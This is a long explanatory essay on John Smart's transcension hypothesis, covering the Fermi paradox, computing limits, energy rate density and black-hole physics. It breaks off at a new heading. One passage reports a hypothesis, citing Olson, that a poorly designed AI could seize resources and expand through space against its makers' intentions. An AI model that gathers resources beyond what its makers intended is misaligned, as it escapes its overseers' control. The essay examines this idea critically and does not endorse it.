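# John Smart's transcension hypothesis: civilizations that turn inward instead of expanding

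## The Fermi paradox and Smart's answer to it

The transcension hypothesis is one of dozens of proposed solutions to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. The American futurist John M. Smart, founder of the nonprofit Acceleration Studies Foundation, published its best-known version in the journal *Acta Astronautica* in 2012. In Smart's view, civilizations move their thinking into ever smaller, denser and faster computers as they advance, instead of spreading among the stars, and they end in a state resembling a black hole, where nobody outside can observe them. Smart calls this process transcension.

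### A galaxy with time to fill up

The Fermi paradox is that alien civilizations have had many chances to arise and spread, yet we see no sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. Fermi published nothing on it, and the argument now known by his name owes more to the astrophysicist Michael Hart. *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (Hart, 1975) begins with what Hart called "Fact A", that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now.

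Hart then asked how long a single spacefaring species would need to spread across the Galaxy. Suppose it sends expeditions at a tenth of the speed of light to the 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and each colony later sends out expeditions of its own. If nobody pauses between trips, the frontier expands at a tenth of light speed and crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If the colonists rest between voyages for about as long as a voyage takes, the time roughly doubles. Even then, the crossing takes less than 1/7,000 of the Galaxy's age, which Hart put at about 10 billion years.

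Hart also calculated how much fuel a ship would need. At a tenth of light speed, a ship's kinetic energy equals 0.5% of its mass-energy, and fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the fuel's mass-energy. If a third of that goes into motion, the ship needs a little over twice its own mass in fuel to get up to speed. It must also carry the fuel for braking, which brings the total fuel at departure to about nine times the ship's mass. Hart thought this "a rather modest requirement", given how cheap hydrogen is.

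Later writers replaced Hart's colonists with self-replicating probes, machines that would mine each new planetary system for the material to build copies of themselves. In *Fermi's Paradox*, a review of the debate, Ćirković (2009) puts the time needed to fill the Galaxy at one million to 100 million years. He compares this with a calculation by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver and colleagues that the typical Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is about 1.9 billion years older than Earth. On those figures, the typical head start is 19 times the longest estimate for filling the Galaxy.

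Some researchers deny that the Fermi paradox needs explaining. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord objected to multiplying single best guesses for the steps that lead from a star to a civilization. In their toy example, a galaxy has 100 billion stars, and a civilization arises only after nine steps, each with a one in ten chance of success. The expected number of civilizations is then 100, and an empty galaxy seems almost impossible. If the nine chances are instead unknown, and each could lie anywhere between zero and one in five, the expected number is still 100, but the probability of an empty galaxy rises to more than 20%, because a few very low values are enough to make the product tiny. Real uncertainty about the origin of life is far wider than this, and the three researchers found a substantial probability that humanity is alone in the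 observable universe.

If, as that result suggests, humanity may well be alone, a silent sky is unsurprising whatever advanced civilizations tend to do, and it gives little reason to believe in transcension. Smart's argument depends on civilizations being common, which he assumes.

### Outward or inward

Most people who worry about the paradox assume what Smart calls the expansion hypothesis, the view that at least some advanced civilizations spread between the stars or build beacons. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2015) describes the standard picture. A growing civilization wants more energy, so it surrounds its star with collectors (a Dyson sphere), then does the same at other stars until, after a few million years, it has enclosed every star in its galaxy. The collectors warm up and glow in the infrared, so such a galaxy should be easy to detect.

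This picture draws on a ranking that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Type I civilization harnesses the energy of a planet, Type II that of a star, and Type III that of a galaxy. Each step multiplies the energy by about ten billion. On this scale, a more advanced civilization is bigger and easier to see.

Smart prefers a ranking by the cosmologist John Barrow, based on how small a structure a civilization can engineer. Civilizations at the lowest rank can manipulate objects about as large as their own members. Those at higher ranks can rebuild genes, then molecules, atoms, atomic nuclei and elementary particles, and those at the highest could alter the structure of space and time. The range of sizes is wider below one metre than above it. There are about 35 factors of ten between one metre and the Planck length, where present physics stops being reliable, compared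 with about 27 between one metre and the width of the observable universe. A civilization could reach Barrow's highest rank without leaving its home system.

Smart calls this domain of very small scales of space, time, energy and matter "inner space." In *Evo Devo Universe?* (2009), a long essay he wrote in 2008, he complains that the expansion hypothesis is so dominant that people assume it without question. He says it points "180 degrees out of phase" with the true direction of intelligence.

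### Where the idea came from

Smart set out the idea in a 2000 web essay as the "developmental singularity hypothesis", and in 2002 the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published his paper on transcension as an answer to the Fermi paradox. Giulio Prisco (2002) summarized the proposal in *Practical Cosmology*, a mailing-list post from that June. He wrote that soon after a civilization becomes able to expand or make contact, it also becomes able to leave for somewhere more attractive, and it does. Prisco found this interesting but preferred other explanations, including a galactic communication network based on physics humans do not yet understand.

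The 2008 essay appeared in NASA's volume *Cosmos and Culture*. In the essay, Smart used "developmental singularity", "inner space" and "transcension" as names for the same hypothesis. In October 2010 he presented it at a conference at the Royal Society's Kavli centre in Buckinghamshire, which he says was its first academic venue. The journal article, *The transcension hypothesis*, followed in September 2012, and Smart released a longer revision in 2018. In the 2012 article's subtitle, he claims that sufficiently advanced civilizations "invariably leave our universe", but in the abstract he writes only that transcension "might also contribute" to solving the Fermi paradox.

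The general idea long predates Smart. Ćirković credits it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocketry pioneer, who wrote about the missing aliens in 1933, well before Fermi raised the question. Tsiolkovsky concluded that much older civilizations had evolved into a kind of "superreason", with near-godly powers and interests that humans could not grasp. Universe Today also names him as perhaps the earliest writer to connect transcension with the paradox. Novelists also explored the idea before Smart. In Vernor Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers who have skipped forward in time find that the rest of humanity has vanished from the Earth, possibly into a technological singularity, the arrival of intelligence that generally surpasses human intelligence. Prisco pointed to Greg Egan's *Diaspora*, in which an alien species called the Transmuters has left for other universes.

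Ćirković groups these ideas under a "transcendence hypothesis": advanced civilizations have turned into "something else" that nobody would recognize as a civilization, rather than destroying themselves or spreading. He lists Smart's proposal, which he knew from its earlier versions, as a variation on this idea, and he calls the whole group vague. The classification seems fair, but the complaint of vagueness fits Smart less well than it fits Tsiolkovsky, since Smart says which way civilizations go, where they end up and what drives them there. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis*, a preprint from July 2026, adds to the group by explaining the silence through what it calls "unconstrained transcension".

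### Twins, fins and universes

According to Smart, civilizations are driven inward by development, in the sense that an embryo develops. He takes the idea from evolutionary developmental biology, or "evo-devo", which studies how the evolution of species and the growth of individual organisms affect each other. Smart distinguishes evolutionary processes, which are experimental, branching and unpredictable, from developmental processes, which converge on the same outcome each time, so that someone who has watched a few runs can predict the next stage.

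Smart usually illustrates this with identical twins. Their fingerprints and brain wiring differ in microscopic detail, but they look alike from across a room and continue to do so as they age, because they mature at similar rates and pass the same milestones in the same order. Chance produces the small differences, while development sets the shared milestones. Smart estimates that only about 2 to 5% of genes steer development in this way. The NASA essay applies the same proportion to the universe, referring to its "contingent 95 percent", but Smart offers no calculation to support extending the figure from genes to the universe.

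Smart applies the model to the cosmos, comparing the Big Bang to a germinating seed and the expanding universe to an embryo. On this view, most of what happens in the universe is unpredictable, including which species arise and what they believe, but a few milestones should occur in order wherever conditions allow: life, intelligence, postbiological intelligence (machines in place of living organisms), and transcension. Smart also reasons that because organisms reproduce and die, the universe should too. To explain how it reproduces, he draws on the physicist Lee Smolin. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Smolin proposed that new universes form inside black holes and inherit their parents' physics with small differences, which would allow a sort of natural selection among universes.

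Smart's comparison with embryonic development is an analogy that he has not derived from physics or biology, and it is weakest where he needs it most. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection has tested their genomes over an enormous number of generations, and biologists know the stages because they have watched many embryos. Twins can be compared with each other, but nobody has observed a second universe or a second civilization to compare with ours.

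Smart's essay also contains a better argument, which does not require the universe to be an organism. Fast swimmers evolve streamlined bodies because water resists other shapes more, and Smart expects the same on any Earth-like planet. Perhaps physics similarly forces dense computing on anyone who wants to think faster. This at least supplies a mechanism. But crabs, jellyfish and sponges also do fine in the sea without being streamlined. Convergence of this kind shows that many lineages will find a good solution, but not that the others disappear, and an answer to the Fermi paradox has to account for those others.

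When Smart restated his views on the Centauri Dreams website in 2021, he argued that development grows more reliable as an organism matures, and pointed out that far fewer failures occur in adults than in newly fertilized embryos. One reader replied that this might be survivorship bias, since embryos with serious defects die early and those without them develop normally. Smart called the pattern "the opposite of survivorship bias". He wrote that organisms grow steadier because they tolerate errors better as they develop and because their maturing regulatory systems actively keep them stable. He could not say which contributes more, though his intuition favoured the regulatory systems. The dispute matters for civilizations because, if the reader is right that early deaths explain the pattern, a civilization's survival past its youth shows only that it avoided early failure, not where it must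 go next.

Smart openly acknowledges that his ideas are speculative. He drops the hyphen from "evo devo" to distinguish his philosophy from what he calls the "legitimate science". He describes the evo devo universe as a "just so" story and "a self-selected and suspicious fantasy that must be held at arms length" until someone can evaluate it more objectively. He also arranges his ideas as three nested models, each of which, he says, is more speculative than the one around it. The outermost treats the universe as an information processor, the next adds evolution and development, and the innermost, transcension, adds black holes as the destination. Because the models are nested, transcension can be no more likely than either of the other two.

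### The argument in steps

Without the biology, the case runs as follows.

1. The leading computing systems use less and less space, time, energy and matter for each computation, a trend that Smart calls STEM compression.
2. Physics limits how dense a computer can become, and the limit is a black hole.
3. Black holes attract advanced intelligence, because they offer the best conditions for computing and learning.
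4. The path is developmental, so it binds all civilizations that survive long enough.
5. Mature civilizations therefore neither travel between the stars nor send signals.
6. The sky is quiet, however many civilizations there have been.

In Smart's hypothesis, civilizations don't spread across the galaxy partly because they turn inward so early. In his essay, Smart suggests that computing on Earth might reach its physical limit within hundreds of years. A civilization that set out at Hart's tenth of light speed and turned inward 500 years later would have got no further than 50 light-years from home, in a galaxy about 100,000 light-years across.

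But Smart's explanation of the silence depends most on step 4. The first three steps could be true of humanity and nearly every other civilization, and the Galaxy could still be full, because by Hart's figures a single civilization that kept expanding would fill it in about a million years. Step 4 is also the step that rests most directly on the analogy with embryos.

Smart does not claim to have proved any of this. He wrote in 2021 that "there is little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs," referring to his conviction that machine intelligence is inevitable on every Earth-like planet. He was more hopeful about the inward path, though no more definite: "Perhaps all of this will even be proven in some future network science."

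## Ever denser computing and the role of AI

The first step of Smart's argument, STEM compression, is the historical claim that computer chips continue a trend, begun with the galaxies, towards computing that uses less space, time, energy and matter. He bases this on where the most complex systems are, how much energy flows through them, and how fast computers have improved.

### Choosing the leading edge

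According to Smart, the leading edge of complexity has moved to a far smaller place at each stage. It once took up whole galaxies, then moved to planets with life, later to cities, and is now moving into chips.

Smart chose a list in which each item sits inside the previous one, so the items were bound to get smaller. A list that ran from cells to bodies, tribes, cities and the world economy would show complexity spreading outward. Chips fit this second list too, since making one takes mines, factories and power stations on several continents.

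Choosing fairly requires a measure of complexity, and Smart borrows his from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014), Chaisson ranks systems by "energy rate density", the energy that passes through a system per unit of time and per unit of mass. A star uses far more total energy than a flower but is surely simpler, and dividing by mass ranks the flower higher. Some of Chaisson's values are listed below, converted to watts per kilogram. The laptop figure comes from a companion paper, *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014).

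| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Reptiles | 0.3 |
| Mammals | 4 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop | 28 |
| Human society | 50 |
| Car | about 100 |
| Boeing 747 | 2,700 |
| F-35 fighter jet | 8,200 |

The values rise roughly in the order the systems appeared. In *The Beginning and the End* (2013), the philosopher Clément Vidal, who works with Smart, treats Moore's law as part of this trend. Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

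Smart quotes a much higher figure for chips, about ten million times that of a brain. That would be 150 kilowatts per gram, so the figure presumably counts only the very thin layer of silicon where the switching happens. The table counts the weight of the whole laptop, which makes its power per gram only about twice the brain's.

The value for human society depends just as much on which mass is counted. Chaisson counts all the energy that people use, including what their machines burn, but divides it by the mass of their bodies alone. He leaves out buildings, roads and vehicles on the grounds that nobody includes clothes when weighing a person. When he calculates the value for a car, however, he does include the car's mass.

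### Is a jet more complex than a brain?

By this measure, a fighter jet is more than 500 times as complex as a human brain. Chaisson accepts this and suggests that moving in three dimensions demands more of a machine. But he also warns that energy rate density is a proposed measure of complexity, "not necessarily of intelligence", and Smart's argument is about intelligence. By Chaisson's account, an infant's brain has a value several times higher than an adult's because it is still growing, yet few people would call the infant more intelligent.

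Energy rate density is also not a direct measure of STEM compression. For a computer, it equals the energy per computation multiplied by the number of computations each gram performs per second. Suppose a new chip performs ten times as many computations per gram, each using a twentieth of the energy. On Smart's terms this is great progress, yet the energy rate density falls by half. It rises only when computations per gram increase faster than the energy per computation falls.

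High values of the measure are also not tied to small places. By Chaisson's figures, energy use per kilogram of human being rose more than tenfold between the hunter-gatherers, who lived in bands of a few dozen to a few hundred, and today's society of billions, while the leading edge spread over the whole planet. Chaisson himself sees no destination in this rise. He calls the path to humankind "aimless", and he notes in the companion paper that the values for engines and aircraft already seem to be levelling off.

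Smart's argument is stronger for computers, which have become vastly smaller, faster and cheaper. The Intel 8080, which started personal computing in the 1970s, had 6,000 transistors, and the Pentium II of the 1990s had 7.5 million. Chaisson found that a laptop weighing 2.2 kilograms and drawing 60 watts roughly matched the early supercomputers, one of which needed about 22 kilowatts for each of its cabinets.

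The largest computers, however, have not become smaller. ENIAC weighed 8.5 tons and drew 50 kilowatts. Titan, the most powerful supercomputer when Chaisson compiled his figures, filled 200 cabinets and drew 8.2 megawatts, about 160 times as much power. People used the gains in efficiency to do more computing. Chaisson describes the same effect with fuel-efficient cars, which people drive more because they cost less to run. Titan does not contradict the trend, since Smart defines compression per computation, but it raises a problem for the next inference, that a civilization whose computations keep shrinking will stop wanting more room.

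### Six hundred years of Moore's law

Smart cites a 600-year limit on this shrinking from *Universal Limits on Computation*, a 2004 paper by the physicists Krauss and Starkman. The limit is not an estimate of when engineers will run out of smaller scales to work at.

Krauss and Starkman start from the accelerating expansion of the universe, which puts all but a finite region out of reach forever. They imagine a civilization that tries to collect as much energy as possible from that region by sending out a shell of self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light. The machines convert the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Once they are more than halfway to the edge of the region, called the horizon, they can no longer send energy back. A region with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, and the stretching of light on the return trip reduces the energy received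 by another factor of eight on average. The civilization collects 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

The horizon also gives off a very faint heat, which sets the lowest temperature at which a computer can run without using energy for cooling. That temperature sets the minimum energy needed to process each bit, and dividing the total energy by this minimum gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the entire future. The two physicists don't show how they get from there to 600 years, but the number fits, because 10¹²⁰ is about 400 doublings of a single bit, and 400 doublings at 18 months each take 600 years.

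The figure is based on the resources of the whole reachable universe, gathered by the most aggressive expansion that physics permits, not on transistor size. It is an upper limit on how long Moore's law can last rather than a forecast, since the machines would have to travel some seven billion light-years to collect the energy.

A civilization that stayed at home and converted the entire mass of its sun into energy would have about 2 × 10⁴⁷ joules, less than the expanding civilization by a factor of 2 × 10²⁰. If it computed at the same very low temperature, it would have 67 fewer doublings available, or 100 years of Moore's law, so it would reach the limit after about 500 years instead of 600.

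### What happens when efficiency runs out

That result gives Smart some support, and a smaller example makes his case more clearly. A galaxy has about 10¹¹ stars, so expanding from one star to all of them multiplies a civilization's resources by 10¹¹, or about 37 doublings. If the efficiency of its computers doubles every two years, the civilization gets the same increase in computing power at home in about 73 years. Hart's colonists would need 650,000 years to cross the galaxy. As long as computers keep improving at anything like this rate, interstellar expansion is a far slower way to gain computing power.

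But the improvement has to stop, because physics limits how much a given amount of matter and energy can compute. As Lloyd (2000) wrote in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Moore's law is "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". A civilization that has reached the physical limit can get no more computation out of its own star, but the other 10¹¹ stars still offer 37 doublings. Efficiency and resources multiply, so perfected computers make each of those stars worth more. And 650,000 years is a short wait for a civilization with billions of years ahead of it.

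This objection is older than Smart's hypothesis. On a mailing list in August 1996, Eugene Leitl suggested that the silence of the skies was a good argument for what he already called "the transcension scenario". The economist Robin Hanson (1996), in *Re: The Great Filter*, answered that once local technological advances run out, "the only route to growth is spatial expansion". Another participant pointed to novels in which exploding populations live inside computers and never expand into the universe. Hanson replied that such stories cover a short time on cosmological timescales, and that a civilization eventually uses up its local negentropy, the order in matter and energy that makes useful work possible.

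Hanson attached two conditions to his argument that civilizations will expand. The argument fails if a civilization can create new universes locally. He also expected growth only where a civilization competes internally, without a strong single government, because then some variant will try expanding and will win by doing so. A civilization that could hold all its members to one policy might stay put. Smart's hypothesis therefore requires either physics that makes local resources unlimited or enough discipline to keep all members from expanding.

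In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) contrasts two models of an advanced civilization. The "empire-state" spreads without limit and uses the resources of an ever larger volume. The "city-state" stays compact and tries to use what it has as well as possible. It relies mainly on the resources of its home planetary system, and if it needs material from nearby stars, it may bring that home instead of settling there. Ćirković notes that Smart reaches very similar conclusions from somewhat different premises, but Ćirković's city-state does not need a black hole.

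Ćirković argues that large civilizations are less efficient because signals take time to cross them and are limited by bandwidth and noise. This is a good reason not to run a single computer across a galaxy, but a civilization could still run many separate ones. He also argues that local resources last much longer than people assume. Fusion in stars turns less than 1% of their mass into usable energy, while the gravitational field of a dead star holds at least ten times as much. A civilization that can tap this energy doesn't need to move when its sun burns out. An efficient civilization would also be hard to see because, like a well-designed street lamp that sends no light into the sky, it would waste little energy.

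The rest of the case is about motives. Living things spread because natural selection favored those that did. Ćirković argues that a postbiological civilization has no genes to pass on and no niches to fill, so it loses the reason to expand. This seems too quick, because Hanson's argument requires only that members of the civilization differ, and that those who gather more resources become more numerous or more powerful. Software that copies itself fits that description at least as well as living things do. Ćirković thinks such competition is only one of many possibilities after biology. That may be right, but it leaves open which possibility comes about.

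### AI and the data centres in orbit

In Smart's account, machine intelligence continues compression beyond the limits of biology and from then on determines how fast that compression proceeds.

Biology seems to be near a limit. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses 20 to 25% of its energy. According to the "expensive-brain hypothesis", which Chaisson reviews, larger brains evolve only when an animal finds more energy or diverts it from another organ, such as the gut. Machines avoid this trade-off because people supply their energy. Smart expects them to be "more miniaturized" and "more resource-independent" than living things.

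The second prediction is hard to reconcile with the industry's plans. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes several of them. In March 2026 SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced Terafab, a chip factory in Texas meant to produce a terawatt of AI computing capacity per year, about 50 times the world's rate at the time. Roughly 80% of that capacity is meant for orbit. In June SpaceX presented its first data-centre satellite, which would carry about 120 kilowatts of computing on solar wings some 70 metres across. The company is seeking permission for up to a million such satellites. Google has a comparable scheme called Project Suncatcher. Ivliev stresses that none of these plans has been shown to work. Still, a terawatt is about a twentieth of all the power that humanity now uses, and Terafab would add that much every year. Its backers want far more sunlight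 as well as the most advanced chips they can get.

Waste heat is a reason to move computing off Earth. All the energy people use ends up as heat. Chaisson calculates that 4,800 terawatts of it, equal to 4% of the sunlight the planet absorbs, would warm the surface by about 3°C. If energy use from sources other than sunlight kept growing at 2% a year from today's 19 terawatts, it would reach that level in about 280 years. To keep growing after that, computing would have to move off Earth or run on the sunlight that already reaches the ground.

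None of this refutes Smart's hypothesis, which allows for a limited early spread through the solar system as long as it ends there. A million satellites around the Earth are still close to home on the scale of the galaxy.

### Would a rational machine send backups?

Two proposals from 2026 disagree about whether AI would end the push to settle the galaxy. In May, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in a Russian science newspaper that civilizations will hand over more and more of their large decisions to AI as those decisions become too complex for people. According to Universe Today, his main point is the rejection of human-like motives for space travel, such as romance. If prestige and romance are the main reasons for settling the galaxy, a rational AI will drop the project.

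Ivliev agrees about prestige but not about the conclusion. He argues that what is rational depends on one's goals, and that a civilization that wants to survive has a plain reason to keep copies of itself elsewhere. With AI, this also takes few resources, since probes need no crew and automated factories can build them. He gives the example of a ten-kilogram probe flying at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which humanity now uses in less than three seconds. A real launch would waste some energy, and braking would take more, but the total would still be tiny. One launch a year for 10,000 years would provide a probe for every star system within about 100 light-years.

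Ivliev argues that a civilization should send the probes if pV > c. Here p is the chance, per billion years, of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilization with no backup, V is the value it places on surviving, and c is the share of its energy that the programme would use. Because c is tiny, almost any concern for the future is enough to justify the probes, unless the civilization thinks itself perfectly safe. It can still devote nearly all its energy to dense computing at home.

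The inequality leaves out whether the backup works. A small probe must survive a flight of thousands of years and then build something worth having, so the left side should be multiplied by its chance of success. But at one launch a year, c is less than a ten-millionth of even humanity's present energy use, so the chance would have to be very small to change the result. The inequality also leaves out a more serious problem, which is that the probes could become rivals. Ivliev proposes strict limits on copying, with regular audits, but news of a fault 100 light-years away takes a century to arrive. A cautious AI might reasonably decide against sending probes, but it is much harder to believe that all AIs would.

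If some civilizations would send probes, the absence of probes needs another explanation. Ivliev concludes that old civilizations with this ability probably never arose close enough to reach us. This explanation relies on such civilizations being rare, an assumption Smart's hypothesis was meant to avoid.

### Good machines and careless ones

Smart also expects restraint because he believes that the ethics and empathy holding a network together grow with its complexity. He therefore expects machine minds to be "more ethical, empathic, and more self-constrained" than biological life could ever be. As evidence he cites human history, particularly Steven Pinker's argument that people have become less violent and Rutger Bregman's that they are more decent than their reputation. When a reader brought up the criticism of Pinker, Smart granted that the decline in violence has been more uneven than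 Pinker showed, but stood by the trend.

Even if the trend is real, it concerns humans, who evolved to live in groups and depend on one another from birth. Machines built differently may not follow it. Many AI researchers hold that intelligence and goals can vary independently, a view that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. On this view, a system can be extremely good at reaching a trivial or harmful goal, and greater intelligence does nothing to correct that goal. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that machines will turn out badly, but if it is true, we can't assume that complexity alone will make them good.

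Even ethical civilizations might not stay at home. Ćirković argues that settlers would contaminate or destroy life on other worlds, which is a strong ethical reason against colonies. Ivliev answers that a scrupulous civilization could watch living planets from a distance and build only on airless rocks. It might even feel obliged to expand to preserve life that would otherwise be lost.

The physicist S. Jay Olson considers how a poorly designed AI could expand through space against its makers' intentions. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) draws on the argument that acquiring resources is a "basic drive" of almost any sufficiently powerful AI, because more matter and energy help with nearly every goal. Such a system would expand as far as it could unless its makers had carefully designed it not to. Olson writes that advanced aliens might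 typically be "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", but an AI they released by accident could still create one of the largest visible things in the universe.

Olson takes this premise from other researchers and does not test it; his work is on the geometry of expansion. But if the premise holds, STEM compression would not prevent expansion. A machine that maximizes its computing would shrink its processors to the physical limit, then gather more matter to build more of them.

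## Black holes as the place where civilizations end up

If a civilization keeps packing its computers more tightly, gravity will eventually limit how dense they can get. Any mass squeezed into a small enough sphere becomes a black hole, and nothing that crosses the sphere's surface, the event horizon, can come back out. Smart thinks civilizations are headed for this limit. He argues that black holes are the best places in the universe to compute, to travel forward in time and to gather energy, and that they may also allow civilizations to meet each other and create new universes. Vidal's paper *Black Holes* (2011), written for the same Royal Society meeting where Smart spoke, adds possible uses as telescopes, waste dumps and starship engines.

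The radius of the horizon is r_s = 2GM/c², where M is the mass, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. It is about 9 millimetres for the mass of the Earth, 2.8 metres for Jupiter and 3 kilometres for the Sun. Because the radius is proportional to the mass, heavier holes are less dense, and a hole of four billion solar masses has an average density close to that of air. The limit therefore applies to very large computers as well as very dense ones. A civilization that spread out and then gathered enough matter in one place would also reach this limit.

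### Well connected but cut off

The case for computing at this limit comes from Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Lloyd imagined a one-kilogram computer that devotes all its mass-energy to processing. Quantum mechanics limits a machine with energy E to 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram. The formula does not include volume, so the computer runs at the same total rate whether it fills a litre or shrinks to a black hole.

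Communication does get faster relative to computation. In the litre-sized version, each bit flips some ten billion times while a signal crosses the machine, so its parts must mostly work separately. In the black hole, a signal gets around the horizon in about the time one bit takes to flip, and every bit can affect every other at each step. That suits problems in which each step depends on the last. In Lloyd's example, however, memory drops from 2 × 10³¹ bits to 4 × 10¹⁶.

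At the sizes Smart has in mind, compressing matter into a black hole no longer reduces its memory. A hole's memory grows with the square of its mass, while the memory of matter at a fixed density grows only in proportion to its mass. On Lloyd's figures, the two are equal at about 6 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, the mass of a large mountain. A hole with Jupiter's mass could hold three trillion times as many bits as the same mass at one kilogram per litre. Compression also gives the civilization better connections, but it doesn't increase the total number of operations per second, because the energy stays the same. With that energy spread over more bits, each bit flips only about 7.5 million times a second, far slower than the clock of an ordinary laptop.

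Lloyd's speed limit may be less firm than it seems. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) constructed mathematical models of quantum computers whose speed grows without limit relative to their energy. Jordan concluded that a cap on speed requires further assumptions, such as limits on how densely information can be stored and how fast it can travel. If so, compactness might matter for speed after all, which would slightly support Smart's hypothesis.

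Getting an answer out is much harder. Lloyd proposed using Hawking radiation, the faint glow through which a black hole slowly evaporates. If the radiation carries away a scrambled form of the information that fell in, an engineer could program a hole by choosing what goes into it and read the result from the radiation. A one-kilogram hole would finish evaporating in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. But Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, put the lifetime of a solar-mass hole at 2 × 10⁶⁷ years. Lifetime scales with the cube of the mass, so a Jupiter-mass hole would last about 2 × 10⁵⁸ years, and for roughly the first half of that time its radiation would look completely random.

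Errors add to the difficulty because correcting them produces disorder that has to be stored, and the hole runs out of room. The number of operations a hole performs over its life grows with the fourth power of its mass, but its storage grows only with the square. Under Reilly and Lloyd's formula, a Jupiter-mass hole could tolerate no more than about one error in 10⁷⁰ operations. They write that the problem appears intractable even for very small holes, and that reading the radiation may be as hard as breaking a very strong code.

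A civilization would not live long inside a black hole. This weakens one reply Smart could make, that nobody outside needs the results if the civilization lives inside. In a hole that doesn't spin, everyone who crosses the horizon eventually reaches the singularity, where known physics breaks down. Lewis and Kwan (2007), in *No Way Back*, studied whether a rocket could delay this. Firing it can help a traveller who fell from farther out, but nobody can last longer than πGM/c³ after crossing the horizon of a hole of mass M. That is 15 microseconds for a hole of the Sun's mass, 15 nanoseconds for one of Jupiter's, and hours for the largest holes. Nothing in established physics lets a structure survive the singularity.

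### Slower clocks

Smart also values black holes as a way to reach the far future. Clocks in strong gravity run slowly compared with clocks far away, an effect called time dilation. For someone hovering at a distance r from the centre of a non-spinning hole,

local time = outside time × √(1 − r_s/r).

To slow time by a factor of a million, the square root must equal one millionth, so r can exceed r_s by only one part in 10¹². At that height, 100 billion years outside would still last 100,000 years for the civilization.

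A structure hovering there over a Jupiter-mass hole would have to withstand more than 10²¹ times the Earth's surface gravity. Incoming light would gain energy by the same factor of a million, so the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, would arrive at 2.7 million degrees from a tiny patch of sky. A civilization could avoid hovering by building a solid, very compact ball, but the physicist Hans Buchdahl proved in 1959 that a stable ball of ordinary fluid matter must be at least 9/8 as wide as a black hole of the same mass. Clocks on its surface would therefore run at least a third as fast as normal.

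Orbiting needs no thrust. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote that a prudent astronaut in the closest orbit around a rapidly spinning black hole could watch an immensely long stretch of the future. Pavlov (2012) quantified this in *On the possibility of observation of the future*. A common estimate of the natural limit on spin is 0.998 of the theoretical maximum, because a black hole that feeds on a disc of gas also swallows some of the disc's light, which slows its rotation.

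| Position | Outside years per local year |
|---|---|
| Innermost stable orbit, no spin | 1.4 |
| Surface of the most compact stable ball | 3 |
| Innermost stable orbit, spin 0.998 | 10.8 |
| Closest bound orbit (unstable), spin 0.998 | 43.8 |
| Hovering one part in 10¹² above the horizon | 1,000,000 |

A stable orbit that slows time by a factor of a million would need a black hole whose spin is within about three parts in 10¹⁸ of the maximum. Physics does not forbid this, but the civilization would have to spin the hole up to that level and then keep out almost all stray light and gas that would lower its spin.

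Smart writes as though a civilization inside a black hole would see the rest of the universe's history pass almost at once. Toporensky and Popov (2022), in *How to delay death and look further into the future*, call this one of the most popular misconceptions about black holes. A traveller who falls in would miss nearly all of that history, because most of the light from later events would not catch up in time. The misconception arises because, to a distant observer, the traveller takes forever to reach the horizon, and so seems to have forever to look back.

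Grib and Pavlov (2009), in *Is it possible to see the infinite future of the Universe*, calculated how much outside history someone sees while falling into a black hole. The unit here is the time light takes to travel a distance equal to the horizon's radius. Someone who drops from rest at four times that radius crosses the horizon after 11.8 units on their own watch, and by then has seen 10.9 units of history at their starting point. Events there appear to run slightly slow because the person is speeding away from the light, so the fall does not carry them into the future. They also see only a finite amount of history between the horizon and the singularity. Toporensky and Popov calculated that a powerful engine can extend the view, but that it remains finite.

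Spinning holes might be an exception. The standard equations for them contain an inner horizon, and Krasnikov (2008), in *Falling into the Schwarzschild black hole*, notes that an astronaut who crossed it would see the death of stars and galaxies. But the light from an infinite history would arrive in a flash, with enormous energy. Grib and Pavlov review calculations in which even small disturbances turn the inner horizon into a new singularity. In some models a traveller could survive this singularity, and in others it would tear them apart. Vidal mentions a proposal by the physicist Vyacheslav Dokuchaev that life could follow stable orbits inside a supermassive hole, but those orbits lie beyond the inner horizon, so the proposal also depends on whether anything could survive crossing it.

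Even where the slowdown works, it has a drawback that Smart needs to address. A civilization that slows its clocks by a factor of a million shortens its wait, but it does only a millionth of the computing that an equally equipped rival does outside. Minds running on computers could also shorten the wait with a timer instead of a black hole. Hippke (2019), in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions*, points out that such minds can change their sense of time by adjusting the clock speed, or hibernate and skip the wait entirely.

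### Feeding on a star

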